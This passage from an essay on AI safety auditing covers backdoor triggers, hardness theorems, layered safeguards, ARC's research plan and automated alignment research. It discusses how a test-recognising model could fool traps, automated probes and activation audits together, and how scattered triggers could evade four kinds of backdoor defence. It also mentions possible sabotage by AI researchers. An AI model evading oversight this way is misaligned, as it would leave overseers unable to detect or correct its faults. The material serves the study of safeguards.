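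Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause it at intervals while it writes many answers, copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm, and drop some of the others. They weight each partial answer so that the final estimate stays correct on average. They use the model's activations to choose which ones to copy, so the method needs no extra training. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also works with whole texts, and explores unusual ones by repeatedly proposing edits to an answer.

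These methods greatly reduce the resources needed to measure a known kind of failure on known prompts. If none of the prompts contains a model's trigger, the estimated failure rate will be low, which is correct for those prompts.

### Layers that may fail together

Neel Nanda doubts that any current approach can make safeguards highly reliable for systems far more capable than people. His rough standard is a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He used to think interpretability was a realistic way to meet that standard, but now thinks its problems are as deep as those of black-box methods, which people have judged more strictly. He admits that his doubt is a forecast about research, and that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

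He therefore recommends combining many imperfect methods. Besides studying activations, developers can read a model's written reasoning, or edit it so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't being tested. They can question several copies that cannot coordinate their answers, or set traps that give a misaligned model a chance to misbehave. Each method might catch something the others miss, and together they make deception riskier for the model.

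How much this helps depends on whether the methods miss the same behaviours. Suppose three methods each miss 10 per cent of hidden behaviours. If their misses are independent, only one behaviour in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose 5 per cent of hidden behaviours are of a kind that none of the methods can find, and each method independently misses one in 19 of the rest. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, but slightly more than 5 per cent get past all three, about 50 times as many as in the first case. A fourth method with the same blind spot would barely reduce this.

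Researchers who reason about worst cases expect such blind spots. Srivastava's preprint argues that a randomly scattered trigger would escape four kinds of backdoor defence. The first looks for clusters in the activations, the second for regular patterns in the weights, the third for slight changes in ordinary behaviour, and the fourth for triggers that stop working when the input changes a little. The preprint gives only a brief reason for each and no experiments. A more familiar example is a model that recognises tests. It could behave well in traps, in automated conversations and while auditors record its activations, so all three methods would fail for the same reason. Reading the model's written reasoning might not help either, because some researchers expect the most capable models to reason in a form that people can't read.

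This is a strong objection to multiplying different methods' miss rates as if they were independent, but a weaker one to using several methods, since a second method can still catch faults the first misses. Auditors could measure the overlap by running every method on the same models and counting the faults they all miss, though only for faults that researchers already know how to plant.

Some safeguards do not depend on recognising the hidden behaviour. Srivastava recommends combining tests and interpretability with limits on a system's design, safeguards during training and monitoring in use. If a bank requires a person to approve every large loan, it limits its losses from any trigger, including one that no auditor could find. This protection depends on the person's judgement, so it would be much weaker for a system whose decisions people cannot check.

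## Dividing research effort between the approaches

Nobody can fund every way of making audits more reliable, and a hardness theorem looks like an obvious reason to drop some. People disagree about how much a theorem should change a research plan, and the answer depends on who is doing the audit.

### What a theorem should change

A proof of impossibility can save years of work, since no amount of skill or money gets round it. A funder should therefore reject any plan for an efficient method that finds every hidden behaviour in every network. Some people treat a hardness theorem as enough reason to reject a research plan outright. When Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, he described its plan in *Returning to ARC*, and one reader commented that it sounded like a bet on P=NP and would fail.

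Christiano replied that the plan may well fail, but that this has nothing to do with P=NP. He is right about that, because ARC wants estimates rather than exact answers, and only for networks whose training it can observe. A hardness theorem can rule out a plan only if the plan promises exactly what the theorem shows to be infeasible, and few serious plans promise that.

Another response is to ask which extra assumption an auditing plan must justify. A hardness theorem holds under stated conditions, so a method that works must violate at least one of them, and its designers should say which. ARC does this for the theorems about obfuscation. These assume that the auditor sees only the finished weights, and ARC plans to monitor training.

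ARC then has to defend the claim that it can build an explanation during training with a reasonable amount of computation. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Researchers can test the second claim on small networks, which makes it more useful than a general dispute about worst cases. The claim that trained networks are benign is a much weaker defence until someone specifies what observation would count against it.

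Researchers can also set a hardness theorem aside until the hard case appears in a real model. Engineers use satisfiability solvers every day even though satisfiability is NP-complete, and they would have gained nothing by giving up in advance. Time spent on obfuscated circuits also leaves less time for the many faults in current models that can be explained without cryptography.

Waiting is risky because a hard case is one that audits miss, so it may do its damage before anybody recognises it. A response also takes time to develop. Christiano expects that if existing methods break down, slowing AI development would probably gain months or years, not decades, and immediate threats would take up much of people's attention. He wants researchers to do some of the thinking beforehand. This is a good argument for some early work on hard cases, but not for any particular amount.

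Asking for the extra assumption is the best default among these responses, because it avoids rejecting a plan to which the theorem doesn't apply while still making the plan's designers consider the theorem. But the assumption may be easy for one auditor to defend and impossible for another.

### The same theorem for different auditors

To judge whether a theorem applies, it helps to ask which networks it covers, what access the auditor has, whether the answer must be exact, and who picks the instance. The table gives the answers for an outside firm that receives finished weights, a developer that has kept full training records, and a monitor that checks each input to a model in use.

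| Question | Outside firm | Developer | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which networks? | Whatever the supplier delivers | Those its own training produces | One model already in use |
| What access? | Finished weights | Weights, data and intermediate versions | The model and the current input |
| Exact or approximate? | Must miss very few faults without failing honest suppliers | An estimated failure rate may be enough | Occasional mistakes may be tolerable |
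| Who picks the instance? | The supplier, who may be dishonest | The training process, unless someone tampers with it | Whoever or whatever produces the input |

The theorems about backdoors in obfuscated networks matter most to the outside firm, because a dishonest supplier can deliver the kind of network they describe. If honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks, the firm cannot certify that the weights are clean, however good its interpretability tools become. It can still look for faults in models from honest suppliers. For protection against dishonest ones, research on what suppliers should have to hand over looks more promising than research on reading weights.

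The developer knows which program trained its model. Gradient descent cannot learn a cryptographic trigger rule from examples, so to rule out such a trigger, the developer has to make sure nobody tampered with the training run. This mostly requires access controls and logs, although it gets harder if AI agents write the training code. The developer also has to check that ordinary training has not hidden something in a simpler way, and the theorem has little bearing on that.

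The monitor doesn't need to determine whether the model has a backdoor, so theorems about judging a whole model don't rule out its task. Christiano and colleagues' theorem about circuits does, because in their game an efficient defender cannot do better than guessing even on a single input. The monitor can avoid this problem by judging the model's proposed actions instead of trying to recognise the trigger, for example by holding every large loan for a person to approve.

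The order changes for the result that random tests almost never contain a rare trigger. That result is a serious problem for an outside firm that relies on testing. A developer may be able to find the training examples that taught the behaviour, if there were any. The monitor is hardly affected, because it doesn't have to search for the trigger and only has to detect that something is wrong when the trigger appears.

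None of the approaches strictly needs the smallest circuit behind a behaviour, so the theorems about finding it matter less to them. But a monitor may have only a second to respond, and even a polynomial-time method could then be too slow.

### Where extra progress is worth most

Even when no theorem rules a project out, researchers have to decide how likely a world to prepare for. Buck Shlegeris has an argument for concentrating on situations where success is about as likely as failure. Suppose the chance of success, *p*, depends on how far progress, *x*, exceeds the difficulty of the problem, *d*, according to the logistic function

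*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*x* − *d*)).

This gives an S-shaped curve with slope *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. An extra 0.1 units of progress would raise a 50 per cent chance to 52.5 per cent, but a 1 per cent chance to only 1.1 per cent. A little more progress makes little difference at either extreme because failure or success is almost certain without it.

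The division of effort also depends on how likely each situation is. Suppose a research group thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that trained networks are easy to audit and a 10 per cent chance that they are hard to audit. Audits would have a 99 per cent chance of success in the first case and a 50 per cent chance in the second.

| Situation | Probability | *p*(1 − *p*) | Value of extra progress |
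|---|---|---|---|
| Networks are easy to audit | 0.9 | 0.0099 | 0.009 |
| Networks are hard to audit | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

Progress on the hard case is worth almost three times as much, even though the group thinks the hard case is unlikely. This is why fairly optimistic people may still work on problems they do not expect to arise. For someone who thinks failure is more likely than success, the same argument favors working on situations that are better than expected.

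The calculation assumes that a year of work produces the same amount of progress in either case. If the hard problem is ten times less tractable, its value per year falls to 0.0025, below that of the easier case. The number of people already working on each problem also matters. If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, one person joining a group of ten adds as much as ten people joining a group of a hundred. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that only 1 to 10 full-time researchers work on ARC's kind of approach, so this factor favours ARC's approach.

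Some work is useful whichever case turns out to be true. Training new researchers or building better test models might add progress in both cases, which would be worth 0.034 by the figures in the table. Such work can therefore be worth more than a project aimed at only one case, even if it produces slightly less progress per year.

The ranking also depends heavily on guesses. If the chance of success in the hard case were 1 per cent instead of 50, work on it would be worth about a ninth as much as work on the easy case. Nobody can measure that probability, so the formula is more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for setting a budget.

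Christiano makes a similar case for ARC. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Those methods include shaping how a model generalises from its training, preventing it from doing harm, and detecting misalignment. He thinks that failures within and across these groups could be closely linked. For example, capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details. More work of the same kind would then add little, and a project that relies on a different assumption would be worth more than its own chance of success suggests.

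He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' labour obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. He has just chosen to lead the organisation, so both estimates should be discounted somewhat.

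Christiano says the main argument against his own project is that developers are not yet pushing existing methods to their limits. He thinks it fairly likely that those methods could work in principle but that people will use them badly. In that case, better use of known methods would prevent more harm than a new theory. He also doesn't want most researchers to follow him, and now thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort on the most promising new methods.

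The two kinds of work overlap, so a funder who supports one also partly funds the other. ARC says its plan effectively requires progress in interpretability, and that its main contribution may be to give interpretability researchers a precise goal.

### Forecasts for the worst-case programme

Christiano and his colleagues made forecasts when they started, which can be compared with what happened. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published in December 2021, they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand clearly what made it difficult. Christiano himself gave two probabilities, which are in the table with his more recent one.

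| Forecast | Year | Probability | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK can be solved in the worst case | 2021 | About 50% | Open |
| Major progress within a year changes the picture of ELK | 2021 | 25% | No solution; ARC later changed its main goal |
| ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time | 2026 | About 10% | Too early to judge |

The 50 per cent figure was the chance that a solution exists, while the 10 per cent figure is the chance that a particular organisation finds and develops one before a deadline, so the drop does not simply reflect a loss of confidence. Nor does one disappointing year refute a forecast that gave a 25 per cent chance of success. The group's shared optimism about 2022 looks less justified, because more than three years after that deadline ARC has neither a solution nor an agreed hard case that defeats every method.

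ELK's central difficulty remains. Christiano says the hardest part philosophically is specifying a hidden fact, such as the diamond's presence, as the cause of what people observe. He has ideas about how to do this but calls them "far from a complete story".

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to translate into experiments on current models. The matching sampling principle is easier to work with because researchers can test any estimator directly against sampling. ARC's switch to this principle has produced theorems and experiments for wide random networks, but Christiano says explaining the tiny trained networks in AlgZoo would still be a huge milestone.

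Christiano and colleagues also expected their research to help even if it found no worst-case solution, by identifying failures for experimenters to measure and training strategies for them to try. There is some evidence for the first benefit, since Mallen and Belrose's work on quirky models and the later experiments with secret words investigated ELK's question in real networks. It is harder to say how much the search for a worst-case solution, as opposed to the description of the problem, contributed to those experiments.

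ARC's current plan should be quicker to judge. Because the plan is now a specific technical bet, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that, if it is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC says it is prepared to abandon any method that scales less well than training. A funder could therefore support the work for a year and then check whether ARC can estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network as well as sampling does. Success would not show that the approach works on language models, but continued failure would be a good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

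### Research by AI systems

All these comparisons assume that people do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote training programs and tested them on small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

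A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks per fault. Each score was the fraction by which the method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The leading method beat the untreated model for all ten faults on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

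For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it overstates the method's performance. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. At about $4 an hour each in model fees, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

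This progress depends on having a score. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten faults with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as ELK. If people cannot tell whether an answer is right, an automated researcher's mistakes or deliberate sabotage may go unnoticed.

Auditing falls somewhere in between. Agents could develop audit tools by trying to raise the detection rate on models with planted faults, since the researchers know what they planted. But detection rates depend heavily on how the faults were planted, so the agents might produce tools that are excellent at finding traces of one training method. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement similarly did not generalise. Automated audit research would need test models made in many ways, including some kinds that the agents never see.

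AI systems can speed up theory as well. ARC's researchers already use them extensively, and ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. Some of that work has a clear measure of success, and agents could take it on. For example, ARC has started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, and it thinks academics could work separately on estimators for other kinds of network. Agents would help less with mechanistic anomaly detection, which nobody has yet stated as a mathematical conjecture. Deciding whether a theorem captures what an auditor needs also takes judgement, even if a computer can check the formal proof.

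Christiano thinks theorists should do conceptual work now, even though a problem that takes a year today might take a week once AI systems improve. He worries that AI systems' strategic and conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, at a time when people are too busy to check it. If he is right, researchers should do the hard-to-check work now and leave more of the measurable work to AI systems. If AI systems also become good at forming concepts, some of that early effort will have been unnecessary, but that would be a smaller loss than reaching a crisis with fast automated researchers and no well-defined problem to give them.
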